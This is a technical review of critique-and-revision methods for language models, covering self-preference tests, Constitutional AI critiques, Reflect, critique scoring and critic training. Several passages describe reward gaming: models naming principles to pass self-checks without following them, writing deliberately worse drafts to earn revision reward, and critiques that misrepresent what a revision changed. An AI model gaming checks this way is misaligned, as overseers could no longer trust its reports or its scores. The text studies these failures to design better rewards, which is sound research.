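They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and found a small edit for each that, according to the checker, fixed the fault and broke nothing else. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the draft appeared without an author. The measure was the difference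 between their rejection rates:

G = r(author) − r(fresh model)

If models were attached to their own drafts, G would be positive. Over 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, so G was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). This is not a detectable effect, though the estimate leans slightly towards authors being more willing to accept corrections.

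Guey and Bougault point out a weakness in the comparison. Authors in all four model families rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, but the fresh models ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on which model was judging. Much of G therefore measures how strict the other model was. A fresh copy of the author's own model would have been a better comparison. The study also leaves out frontier models and matters of taste such as style and argument, where a bias would more easily affect decisions.

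A model sorted the authors' reasons for rejecting 39 good edits and classed 38 as objections to a flaw in the edit and one as a preference for the original. In one case, an edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The checker passed that edit because it tests only the listed instructions. If the objection was right, the reviser was correct to refuse the edit, but an experiment that relied only on the checker would have counted the refusal as a mistake.

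In the identical-draft experiment in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, the reviser succeeded more often on another model's drafts than on its own in all six comparisons, by 1 to 9 points. These results hint at an effect, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An operator who suspects such an effect can test for it by giving the same drafts and critiques to the model that wrote them, in its original conversation, and to a fresh copy of that model.

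## Critiques that cite a principle without changing the answer

The model that rejected an edit because it spoiled a limerick's rhyme may have been right to keep its draft. Pipelines built on written principles require a critique of every draft, including drafts that break no principle, so the question of whether a draft needed changing comes up all the time. If the answer stays the same, the reviser may have ignored a sound critique, or there may have been nothing to fix.

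### Why the critique has no effect

The critique request may presume that the answer has a fault. Bai and colleagues used sixteen critique requests, and nine of them presume this. Four ask for the strongest argument against an answer, and five ask for ways in which it is, or may be, harmful or objectionable. The other seven are more open, but only one makes the remedy conditional on finding a fault, with the words "If so".

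If a request for critique produces an objection to a good answer, the reviser is right to discard the objection, but the model will appear to anyone reading the log to have ignored a criticism.

The principle may also have little to do with the question, because each round draws it at random. One of the sixteen principles is about misogyny and gender bias. The chance of drawing it at least once in four rounds is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%, whether the question is about sexism at work or a neighbour's wifi. Over the whole training set, that principle would account for about 46,000 of the 731,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles on the list made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. This would be expected if most principles led to the same general clean-up, though the scores alone can't establish that they did.

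*Statutory AI* avoids the random draw by sorting each prompt into a category of harm and supplying the articles of the French penal code for that category. The articles can still fit the prompt poorly. The only article for disclosing confidential information covers people who hold the information through their position, profession or a temporary assignment. A critic that read it literally could find no violation in an answer that helps a stranger find someone's home address.

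Some critiques cite a rule without saying what to change in the answer. *Statutory AI* prompts the critic to judge whether the answer could lead to a violation of the articles and, if so, to explain why, with citations. It doesn't prompt the critic to say what should change, so the reviser has to work out which passages to cut. The revision prompt forbids harmful content but also encourages citing the articles, and adding a citation is easier than removing the harm.

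Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case of such critiques in *Reflect*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that their own critique loop had revised, and found that running the loop on the fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it on the original model. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to mention principles by name, so its drafts passed the loop's self-check without following them. They also think their judge model probably favours answers that list each principle. A check should therefore look for the change that the principle calls for, and give no credit for naming the principle.

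Finally, the draft may already comply, as in the second round of the grocery-store run.

### A check for each case

An unchanged answer is acceptable if the draft was already sound. An operator should judge the draft before reading the critique, because a confident critique can make a sound answer look faulty.

| Possible reason | Check | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| The request presumed a fault | Repeat it in neutral words that allow "no fault" as an answer | If the objection disappears and the draft passes on its own, the answer was rightly unchanged |
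| The principle does not apply | Ask someone who has not read the critique whether it bears on the question | If it does not, the answer was rightly unchanged |
| The critique names a rule but no change | Add the specific change and run the reviser again | If the answer now changes, the critique was too vague; if not, the problem is on the reviser's side |
| The draft already complies | Score the draft against the principle | If it passes, the answer was rightly unchanged |
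| None of the above | Confirm that the draft and the revision break the principle in the same way | The reviser ignored the critique or could not carry it out |

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found different kinds of failure. The critiques by Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, and following them would have made it more dangerous. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but its revisions added warnings and kept the harmful content. Of these failures, only Llama 3.1's came from not acting properly on a sound critique. Checking only whether the text changed would miss this failure, because the added warnings change the answer.

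### Harm left after four rounds

*Statutory AI* compares the Constitutional AI loop, with four rounds and randomly drawn principles, with a single round that uses matched legal articles. The test set was 1,000 adversarial prompts that fit its five categories of harm. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful:

| Model | Drafts | After four rounds with random principles | After one round with matched articles |
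|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

The four rounds removed most of the harm, but between one in seven and three in ten answers were still harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge, rated more answers harmful than the first judge did after both methods (42.8% for Mistral after the four rounds), and its ratings also favoured the legal articles for every model. The single round took less than half as long as the four rounds.

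The two methods also had different revision prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that relevant principles make critiques more effective. The prompt for the legal articles includes an instruction to pay special attention to the critique and a ban on anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context". Many adversarial prompts hide a harmful request inside a story, so that ban alone could account for much of the difference. The choice of test prompts also favoured the legal method, since it has no articles for harms outside its categories.

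A cleaner test would keep the revision prompt and the number of rounds fixed and vary only whether the model gets matched articles, articles from another category, or just the category's name. *Statutory AI* raises the possibility that the name alone is enough and doesn't settle it, though it reports preliminary signs that the full articles help.

### Allowing the answer to stand

The simplest remedy is a critique request that allows for a draft that needs no changes. Chacón Menke and Phan told the critic to identify whether the answer was harmful and to recommend a refusal "if necessary". While trying out prompts, they found that these words, together with an explicit list of the kinds of harm, prevented false positives, in which the critic flags a harmless answer and the reviser changes it needlessly. They give no figures and credit the two changes jointly, so the effect of "if necessary"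 alone is unknown. Adding it is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

Reflect, the method that Bell and colleagues published in January 2026, makes the choice a separate step. The model drafts an answer with the whole list of principles in its prompt, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If sᵢ is the score on principle i, the rule is

revise if min(s₁, …, sₙ) < 3

The draft is the final answer unless the model revises it. When the model revises, its prompt includes the scores, so the critique can address the principles that the draft failed.

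In one printed run, GPT-4.1 mini declined to explain how to harass people online, then gave its draft a score of 1 for gentle humour and 2 for stating its confidence. The critique asked for both. The revision added a joke about a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives and a passage on how certain the effects of harassment are. Each addition is easy to trace to a low score, although the joke probably did not improve the answer.

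A single low score triggers a revision, so a long list of principles makes needless revisions more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the model fails a sound draft on each principle 5% of the time. With twelve principles and independent errors, it would revise 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, of sound drafts. Bell and colleagues report that the self-scores tend to err by flagging violations that their judge model does not find.

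They also compared Reflect with a version of Self-Refine that they had adapted to use principles. The table shows the share of the judge's ratings that counted as violations. One list contained unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West, and the other contained only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Unusual principles | Familiar principles |
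|---|---|---|
| Draft | 7.72% | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3.45% | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 1.84% | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, full run | 1.40% | 0.53% |

The heavier method left fewer violations of the unusual principles than Reflect did, though a full run used more than five times as many tokens. The drafts nearly always met the familiar principles, and the heavier method ended with more violations of these than it started with. This fits the idea that revising a compliant draft can only do harm. But if the judge rated 500 answers on three principles each, the percentages in the last column correspond to only 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations, and chance could easily produce such differences.

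### Training a model to choose

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026), by five of the six researchers behind Reflect, describes Reflect-Reasoning, a later method that trains models to decide for themselves whether to revise their drafts. In a single output, the model writes a draft, reasons briefly about the principles, and writes KEEP or REVISE, adding a critique and a revision after REVISE.

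The paper gives an example of each. A draft about choosing a phone discloses that it comes from an AI and gives balanced advice, so the decision is KEEP. The other draft bluntly refuses a request connected with separatist activities. The critique approves of the refusal but objects that it offers no lawful alternatives, and the revision keeps the refusal and suggests community forums, educational campaigns and taking part in democratic processes.

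The model first learns the format from examples in which it wrote the draft and GPT-4.1 wrote everything after it, and then trains with reinforcement learning. The researchers discarded some of the KEEP examples from the first stage so that two thirds of the set were REVISE, to encourage attempts at revision. Each example comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, and the main tests use 16 others the model has never seen.

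The table compares the trained models with a prompted version, in which the same models before training go through the steps one prompt at a time. The revision rates cover all the test sets, and the win rates cover the unseen principles, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and ties counting as half a win:

| Model | Prompted version revised | Trained version revised | Trained version's win rate, all cases | Win rate when both revised |
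|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 46.5% | 96.9% | 66.8% | 55.0% ± 5.5 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | not given | not given | 84.5% | 58.6% ± 10.7 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | 21.0% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 64.6% ± 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 98.6% | 77.0% | 76.9% ± 3.6 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 62.8% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 82.9% ± 3.9 |

The trained models hardly use the option to keep a draft. Qwen revised every time, so its decision to revise doesn't indicate whether a draft needed it. The researchers chose prompts that tend to conflict with the principles, so many drafts may have needed work. Still, an operator should test such a model on drafts that people have confirmed as sound before relying on its decision to keep or revise.

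The last column helps separate better revising from more frequent revising. Mistral and Tulu kept nearly all their advantage when both versions revised, which suggests that their revisions had improved. For the two Olmo models, the interval includes 50%, so the judge's preference could be chance. The larger Olmo model's and Qwen's win rates fell by 26 and 18 points, which suggests that much of their overall advantage came from revising where the prompted version had kept its draft. But the cases where both versions revised may also be easier or harder than the rest.

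The trained models' final answers were on average about twice as long, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers counted only pairs in which both versions revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the other, the trained Tulu still won 75.8% of them and the trained Mistral 73.1%. Olmo-3 7B won 45.2%, with a wide margin of error, and the other two models had only about ten such pairs each. In a small check, people also favoured the trained version on the unseen principles, with a win rate of 77% over 28 pairs, but the judge agreed with the majority of people on only 61% of those pairs.

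### Two comparisons in the reward

The reward in the second stage includes two comparisons by a judge model, one of which is between the revision and the model's own draft. If this were the only comparison, a model could earn the reward by learning to write worse drafts and then repairing them, because a revision beats a bad draft more easily. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, for example, a revision worth 7 may lose to a draft worth 7.5, but it will easily beat a draft worth 3.

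The other comparison closes this loophole by setting the draft against an answer from a frozen copy of the original model. A deliberately poor draft loses that comparison. There is also a bonus for winning both. With the paper's default weights, and leaving out smaller adjustments for format, length and rank among several attempts, the rewards are:

| Draft against the frozen model's answer | Then | Reward |
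|---|---|---|
| Wins | Revision beats the draft | 0.80 |
| Wins | Model keeps the draft | 0.20 |
| Wins | Revision loses to the draft | 0.14 |
| Loses | Revision beats the draft | 0.00 |
| Loses | Model keeps the draft | −0.20 |

A bad draft followed by a good revision gets no reward, while a good draft followed by a better revision gets 0.80, so the model isn't rewarded for writing bad drafts on purpose.

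The same numbers help explain why the models nearly always revise. Once a draft has beaten the frozen model's answer, keeping it earns 0.20. A failed revision costs only 0.06 of that, while a successful one adds 0.60. If p is the chance that the revision wins and there are no ties, revising pays when

0.60p > 0.06(1 − p)

which holds for any p above about 9%. For Mistral, the researchers removed the penalty for a failed revision altogether. A larger penalty, or a reward for correctly keeping a compliant draft, would make KEEP a more serious option.

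Neither comparison evaluates the critique, because the judge receives only answers and principles, and the format score measures only the structure of the output. A model could therefore learn to write better revisions while its critiques became irrelevant to them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* acknowledges that its results cannot rule out that training produced "final responses that are not faithful to the underlying reasoning".

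### Does revision harm smaller models?

A survey from 2025 claims that revision degrades answers in models below about 50 billion parameters. If that were true, most of the models in these studies would be too small to benefit. The results for principle-based revision mostly contradict it:

| Model and test | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, violations of twelve principles (Bell and colleagues) | 4.0% | 2.9% |
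| Mistral 7B, violations of ten principles (Bell and colleagues) | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B, harmful answers after four rounds (*Statutory AI*) | 80.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, harmful answers after four rounds (*Statutory AI*) | 57.3% | 14.9% |

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B removed all harmful content in several categories, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less at about the same size. A model's family evidently matters as well as its size. But the procedure may have put Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage. Chacón Menke and Phan first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by editing its internal activations, which lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing.

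*Constitutional AI* doesn't support the threshold either. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, so it has no results well above 50 billion to compare with those below. Revision could look harmful in a test of helpfulness alone, because those scores fell as harmlessness scores rose with each revision.

So the claim doesn't hold in general, at least for harmlessness and for following stated principles. Some small models do fail to benefit, such as the smallest ones in the study by Saunders and colleagues. An operator with a small model should measure both the quality the principle is meant to improve and any quality the revision might make worse, rather than rely on a size limit.

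### Is the critique a useful record?

Bai and colleagues kept their critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* develops this idea. A hospital or school that supplies its own principles could read how the model interpreted them in a particular case, which a final answer or a reward model's score would not show. It could then object to the interpretation as well as the answer.

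As with the grocery-store run, the objection is that a critique gives the reader a plausible but false explanation if it did not drive the revision. This is a reasonable objection to *Constitutional AI*, where the large models revised about equally well with or without critiques.

Even when a critique influences a revision, someone who reads only the critique can be misled about what else changed. Bell and colleagues report a run in which Claude Haiku 3.5 gives advice on taking notes in lectures. The critique asks for local resources and for keeping the existing educational content. The revision adds campus workshops, tutoring centres and libraries, but it drops most of the original instructions, including how to use each part of the page in the Cornell method.

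Bell and colleagues reply to the objection that in Reflect, the model writes the critique before the revision and has it as input while writing the new answer. They argue that this order keeps the critique from being a rationalisation after the fact. It does rule out the crudest kind, an explanation written for a finished revision, but it only allows the critique to influence the revision and doesn't show that it did. The Constitutional AI loop has the same order, and so did the second grocery-store round, where the answer changed after a critique that requested nothing. Bell and colleagues themselves warn that a trace may misrepresent how the response came about.

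A better defence is that a critique can be useful even if it didn't affect the revision. If it correctly identifies a fault that remains in the final answer, it can help a human reviewer find that fault much faster. The critique must be accurate for this, but accuracy is easier to check than whether the critique drove the revision. Defending critiques this way means treating them as warnings about the answer and giving up the claim that they explain it.

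The most direct test of the stronger claim would be to alter the critique, as in the example of the tenants' notice. In a principle-based pipeline, this would naturally mean replacing the flagged principle and its request with another principle and request that fit the question equally well. The revision request should not restate the principle, because the reviser could then follow the request and ignore the critique.

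Another test would measure how much a reader learns about the revision from the critique. One group would see the draft, the revision request and the critique, while another would see only the draft and the request. Both would predict what the revision will change. If they predict equally well, the critique adds nothing as a record of the changes, however sensible it sounds. If readers of the critique predict the additions well but miss the deletions, as they probably would in the note-taking case, the operator should show them the critique alongside a comparison of the draft and the revision.

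## Scoring a critique by the improvement it produces

An accurate critique can still fail to help the reviser, for instance because the reviser can't carry it out. Its grade therefore depends on whether the grader reads only the critique or also the revision that follows. This choice matters more now that developers use such grades as rewards for training critics, because a critic can learn to exploit any flaw in the grading.

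### Reading the critique by itself

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, grade a critique by checking its claims one at a time. In their method, MetaCritique, GPT-4 splits the critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. GPT-4 also writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the draft, which serve as references. This gives two scores:

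precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

The overall grade is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if eight of a critique's ten claims are true and it covers three of six reference claims, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

Precision and recall measure different weaknesses. Critiques by human annotators averaged 83% for precision and 61% for recall, while those by Auto-J, an open critic model, averaged 76% and 71%. The human critiques made fewer false claims but left more out, as expected given that they had about three claims each and model-written ones had about eight.

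MetaCritique's F1 scores have a correlation with scores based on human labels of 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. But this comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human annotators labelled the same list of claims that MetaCritique used, against the same GPT-4 references, and the same formula turned their labels into scores.

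A more relevant test is whether critiques with higher grades lead to better revisions. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers using each of two critiques, and both GPT-4 and human judges more often preferred the revision made with the higher-scoring critique. Saunders and colleagues selected critiques by predicted human ratings and got better revisions when they selected from a larger pool. So reading a critique gives some indication of its usefulness.

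Sun and colleagues warn that recall does not suit creative tasks, where no reference critique could list every good suggestion. The method also counts every claim equally, so missing a fatal error lowers the score no more than missing a trivial one. And a critique can score well without containing anything the reviser can act on, which is the reason *EnGRICH* (2026) gives for adding a second evaluation, in which models edit their answers using the critiques.

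### RealCritic's closed loop

For problems with a known answer, a common shortcut is to check only whether the critique correctly calls the solution right or wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students read critiques that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, had graded this way. In 26% of the critiques, the verdict was right but the analysis was poor, which is nearly a third of those with a right verdict. For example, a critic might correctly reject a solution but blame the wrong step.

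RealCritic, released in January 2025, grades the correction instead. The model under test receives a question and a solution, checks the solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a corrected version. Its score is the share of corrected versions with the right final answer. Tang and colleagues use the control theory term "closed loop" for this method because the correction is used to judge the critique. In one example, three people mow lawns together for two hours. The first solution rounds each person's total down and gets 9 lawns. According to the critique, partly mown lawns count when people work together, and the corrected answer is 10.

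The benchmark has 2,093 solutions, about half of them correct, from eight datasets. Five contain mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. A model can criticise its own solutions or those of other models, once or over several rounds. The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets for a single round:

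| Model | Solving directly | After criticising its own solution | After criticising another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that only o1-mini, the one reasoning model in the group, improved its own solutions. They also conclude that every model improved the solutions of others, since only about 50% of those were right to begin with.

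Both conclusions are less certain than they seem. When o1-mini solved the problems directly, it scored only 20% on College Math and 68% on ARC, while the other models scored at least 40% and 86%. Self-critique raised its accuracy on these two datasets by 24 and 19 points but lowered it on the other six by an average of about 3 points. A model this capable may have scored poorly on its first attempts for an incidental reason, such as the format of its answers.

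The 50% baseline is also too low, because a model could ignore the solution it was given and solve the problem from scratch. Four of the six models wrote critiques that improved the set of solutions from another model, but they did better when they solved the problems directly.

Tang and colleagues anticipated that a model might skip the critique and write a new solution. They added a check for this and had people read 100 outputs, of which 98 followed the required procedure. This shows that the models wrote a critique before the correction, but not that the correction depended on it. The same model writes both, so a low score could come from a bad critique or a bad correction. These models date from 2024. Newer ones would score higher, but their scores would be just as ambiguous.

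### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, let one model criticise and another revise. They define the critique utility of a critique c as the probability that a revision made with it beats the draft:

CU(c) = P(y₁ beats y₀), where y₁ is a revision of y₀ made with c

To estimate it, they sample M revisions with the same critique and have a judge model compare each with the draft:

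CU(c) ≈ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

Each s is 1 if the revision wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the draft wins.

In an invented example, a reviser writes eight revisions with a critique, and the judge records six wins, one tie and one loss. The critique utility is (6 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.8125. The reviser then writes eight revisions of the same draft without the critique, which get five wins, one tie and two losses, or (5 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.6875. Only the difference, 0.125, can be credited to the critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a study of critics for AI agents, uses a similar subtraction to report how much its critic adds beyond trying again without a critique.

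The difference in this example is exactly one win, so chance could easily produce it. An operator would need roughly 80 revisions of each kind to bring the 95% margin of error down to 0.125. That is a lot of revisions for one critique, but the average over many drafts gives a reliable score for a critic.

### Training a critic on its utility

Yu and colleagues turned this score into a training method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization. They started with 8,000 drafts of dialogue, summaries, answers to questions, mathematics and code. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques, and the model that had written the draft revised it five times with each. Qwen2.5 72B then compared every revision with its draft twice, swapping their order the second time.

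Training moves the critic towards this distribution:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(CU(c) / β)

The critic becomes more likely to write high-utility critiques, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so raising a critique's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. With five revisions per critique, changing one revision from a loss to a win raises utility by 0.2, so luck can have a large effect on an individual critique's weight. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five revisions may be too few.

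The reward in this training only compares critiques of the same draft, so subtracting the score for direct revision would not change the training. It would lower the utility of all four critiques by the same amount and leave their relative weights unchanged. The subtraction is essential, however, for judging how much a critic helps.

In tests on new prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, training raised the average utility of Llama 3 8B's critiques from 75.8 to 84.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Direct revision scored 72.6, so the untrained critic had added only about 3 points. The benefit of the trained critic depended heavily on the reviser:

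| Reviser | Direct revision | Revision with the trained Llama 3 8B critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7 | 82.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.4 | 86.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5 | 89.1 | 1.6 |

The raw score is highest in the last row, where the critique contributed least. Other trained critics raised Llama 3 70B's score by up to 6 points, but every untrained critic lowered it. Even the model's own critiques lowered it to 85.5.

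The method also improved accuracy on problems with known answers, so its gains do not depend entirely on a judge's preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42% of the drafts were correct. Accuracy rose to 54% after direct revision, 58% with the untrained Llama 3 8B critic and 71% with the trained one.

Yu and colleagues also trained critics by having a judge compare pairs of critiques without seeing any revisions. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered critique utility from 75.8 to 72.9. Human raters only slightly preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques to those of the critic trained on critique preferences (38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties), but they clearly preferred the revisions made with them (47.5% to 27%). In one case, the critic trained on critique preferences asked for citations to academic studies, and the reviser made things up.

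Another reason to grade revisions is that annotators agree more about them than about critiques. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 59% to 63% of critique comparisons and 74% to 80% of revision comparisons.

When a task has checkable answers, critiques can be scored without a judge's preferences. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a code critic using the results of running the revised programs. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) estimates a critique's quality from the number of correct answers among several revisions.

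### How outcome scores mislead

The last row of the reviser table shows the most common error, which is crediting the critique for improvements that an able reviser made without its help. A weak reviser can cause the opposite error, in which a good critique scores poorly because the reviser fails to use it.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B revises a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shapes its plot and themes. A critique by Qwen3-8B asks for a few local changes, such as adding a rival, and the reviser makes most of them. A critique by the larger Qwen3-32B asks for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The reviser adopts a few symbols but does not connect the rival to the climax. A judge rated the larger model's critique higher when reading it alone (9.00 versus 8.33 out of 10), but rated the revision's adherence to it much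 lower (3.50 versus 8.75).

Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, but they also measured the general pattern on 1,000 writing tasks. They replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model and kept everything else fixed. The changes below are on ten-point scales:

| What changed | Rating of the critique alone | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser (five comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
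| Larger reviser, same critique (four comparisons) | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but revisers did not follow them any better on average. Larger revisers followed the same critiques much more closely. An operator who can afford only one larger model should therefore probably use it as the reviser.

The paper slightly overstates how unreliable the benefit of larger critics is. The gain rose with a larger critic in all five comparisons, by 0.13 and 0.15 for the two Llama revisers. That is about 1.4 points on the 100-point scale of the paper's other results, more than most of the differences between training rewards reported below. The larger revisers' greater gains may also have little to do with the critiques, since these revisers would probably have improved the drafts more even without critiques.

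The judge can also distort the score. If it favours long answers, a critic can raise its utility by always recommending more detail. Comparing critiques of the same draft does not remove this bias, because some call for more material than others. Kim and colleagues instruct their judges not to reward unnecessary length. This instruction is easy to add, but an operator should also check whether the critiques still help when the revision is no longer than the draft.

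A critique can also score well because it contains the correct answer. *DeepCritic* (2025) marks the revision results for one critic, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as biased because the critic produced the correct answers while writing its critiques. A reviser that copies such an answer will be right even if the critique doesn't identify the error in the draft. This could explain some of the GSM8K improvement in Yu and colleagues' study, since Llama 3 8B was probably better at mathematics than some of the models it was criticising. If the purpose is to test how well a critic diagnoses errors, the operator should mask the final answer in each critique, as *Feedback Friction* did, and score the revisions again.

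### TAIScore

In August 2026 Kim and colleagues introduced TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a reward designed to avoid crediting a critique for an unrelated improvement. It comes from a judge model that sees the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. The judge first gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10, which cover adherence, targeted improvement, the quality of the critique (whether it is faithful to the draft, specific, important and actionable), and whether the critique and revision still fit the original task.

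The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which alone is the reward. The judge writes the four diagnostic scores first and can take them into account, but no formula combines them. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the critique is vague or if the revision improved for unrelated reasons. For instance, when the short-story reviser left the abrupt ending alone and cut a dull paragraph, an outcome score could be high, but the TAIScore should be low.

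The critic learns through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input. Here the critic writes four critiques of one draft, the reviser makes one revision with each, and the judge scores all four results. The advantage of critique i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores)

where rᵢ is its TAIScore. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With invented scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. All four critiques address the same draft, so the critic cannot earn more by starting from a worse one.

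Subtracting the mean removes any benefit the reviser would get from rewriting the draft without a critique, because that benefit is the same for all four critiques. But each critique gets only one revision, which may turn out well by chance. An outcome reward credits the critique for this luck, whereas the TAIScore judge can check whether the improvement is related to what the critique asked for.

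### Results against simpler rewards

Kim and colleagues trained three Qwen3-8B critics that differed only in their reward. The outcome-only judge compared the revision with the draft, without access to the critique. The critique-only judge rated the critique, without access to the revision. They also compared these critics with gpt-oss-120B, which they used as a critic without further training.

They evaluated each critic in two ways on WritingBench, where the original drafts by Qwen3-8B averaged 72.33 out of 100. One was the gain from a single revision. The other was the reviser's score on new answers after they had trained it to prefer successful revisions to their drafts:

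| Critic | Gain from one revision | Score after training the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 1.49 | 75.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, critique-only reward | 1.90 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only reward | 2.11 | 75.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, TAIScore | 2.78 | 75.96 |

TAIScore came first in both columns, but some of the differences were very small. It beat the outcome-only reward by 0.67 points in the first column and 0.33 in the second. On a benchmark of research reports, the two scored 82.63 and 82.38 for quality. The largest lead was on the creative part of HelloBench, another writing benchmark, where TAIScore led 53.8 to 45.1. The paper's standard deviations cover three sets of answers from the same trained model, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

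Part of TAIScore's lead over the outcome-only reward could also come from its finer scale. TAIScore has ten possible values, while the outcome-only reward has three (worse, equal or better). If all four revisions beat the draft, every critique gets the same outcome-only reward and the critic learns nothing from that draft. A fairer test would give the outcome-only judge a ten-point scale too.

People also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts. They preferred the TAIScore version's answer on 35 prompts and the gpt-oss-120B version's on 7, with 7 ties and one case without a majority. This is good evidence that a small trained critic can be more useful than a much larger untrained one. But people did not compare TAIScore with the two simpler rewards, so the evidence that its extra checks are necessary is much weaker.

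### Agreement between judges

The judge model, gpt-oss-120B, supplied the rewards. To check its scores, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges agreed on the top revision for 89.5% of prompts.

This figure overstates how well the judges agree. The scores are whole numbers, so a judge can give several critiques the same top score, and the researchers counted a match if the two judges' top groups had any critique in common. If each judge picked two of the four critiques at random, their choices would overlap 83% of the time. The paper does not report how often critiques tied for the top score. Agreement on pairs of critiques is more informative. When both judges ranked one critique in a pair above the other, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is reasonable agreement, but both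 judges are language models and could share a bias, such as a preference for length. Having people rate the same critiques and revisions would be a stronger check.

### Matching the critic to the reviser

A critic trained with one reviser may ask for changes that suit only that reviser. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic with different revisers, then used each to train Qwen3-8B:

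| Reviser used to train the critic | Improvement in Qwen3-8B's score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (matched) | 3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.29 | 74.62 |

The matched critic did best, beating the next by 0.88 points. However, Qwen3-8B is also the largest of the three revisers, so the critic may have done better because it trained with a more capable reviser rather than because it trained with the one it was later paired with. Training another critic with a reviser larger than Qwen3-8B would distinguish between these explanations.

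Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, so an operator who replaces the reviser should test the critic again. Kim and colleagues also updated the critic and the reviser in turn over three rounds, with the same total amount of training data. This raised the score from 75.96 to 76.72, and people preferred the result by 36 to 5.

### Critique-RL's two stages

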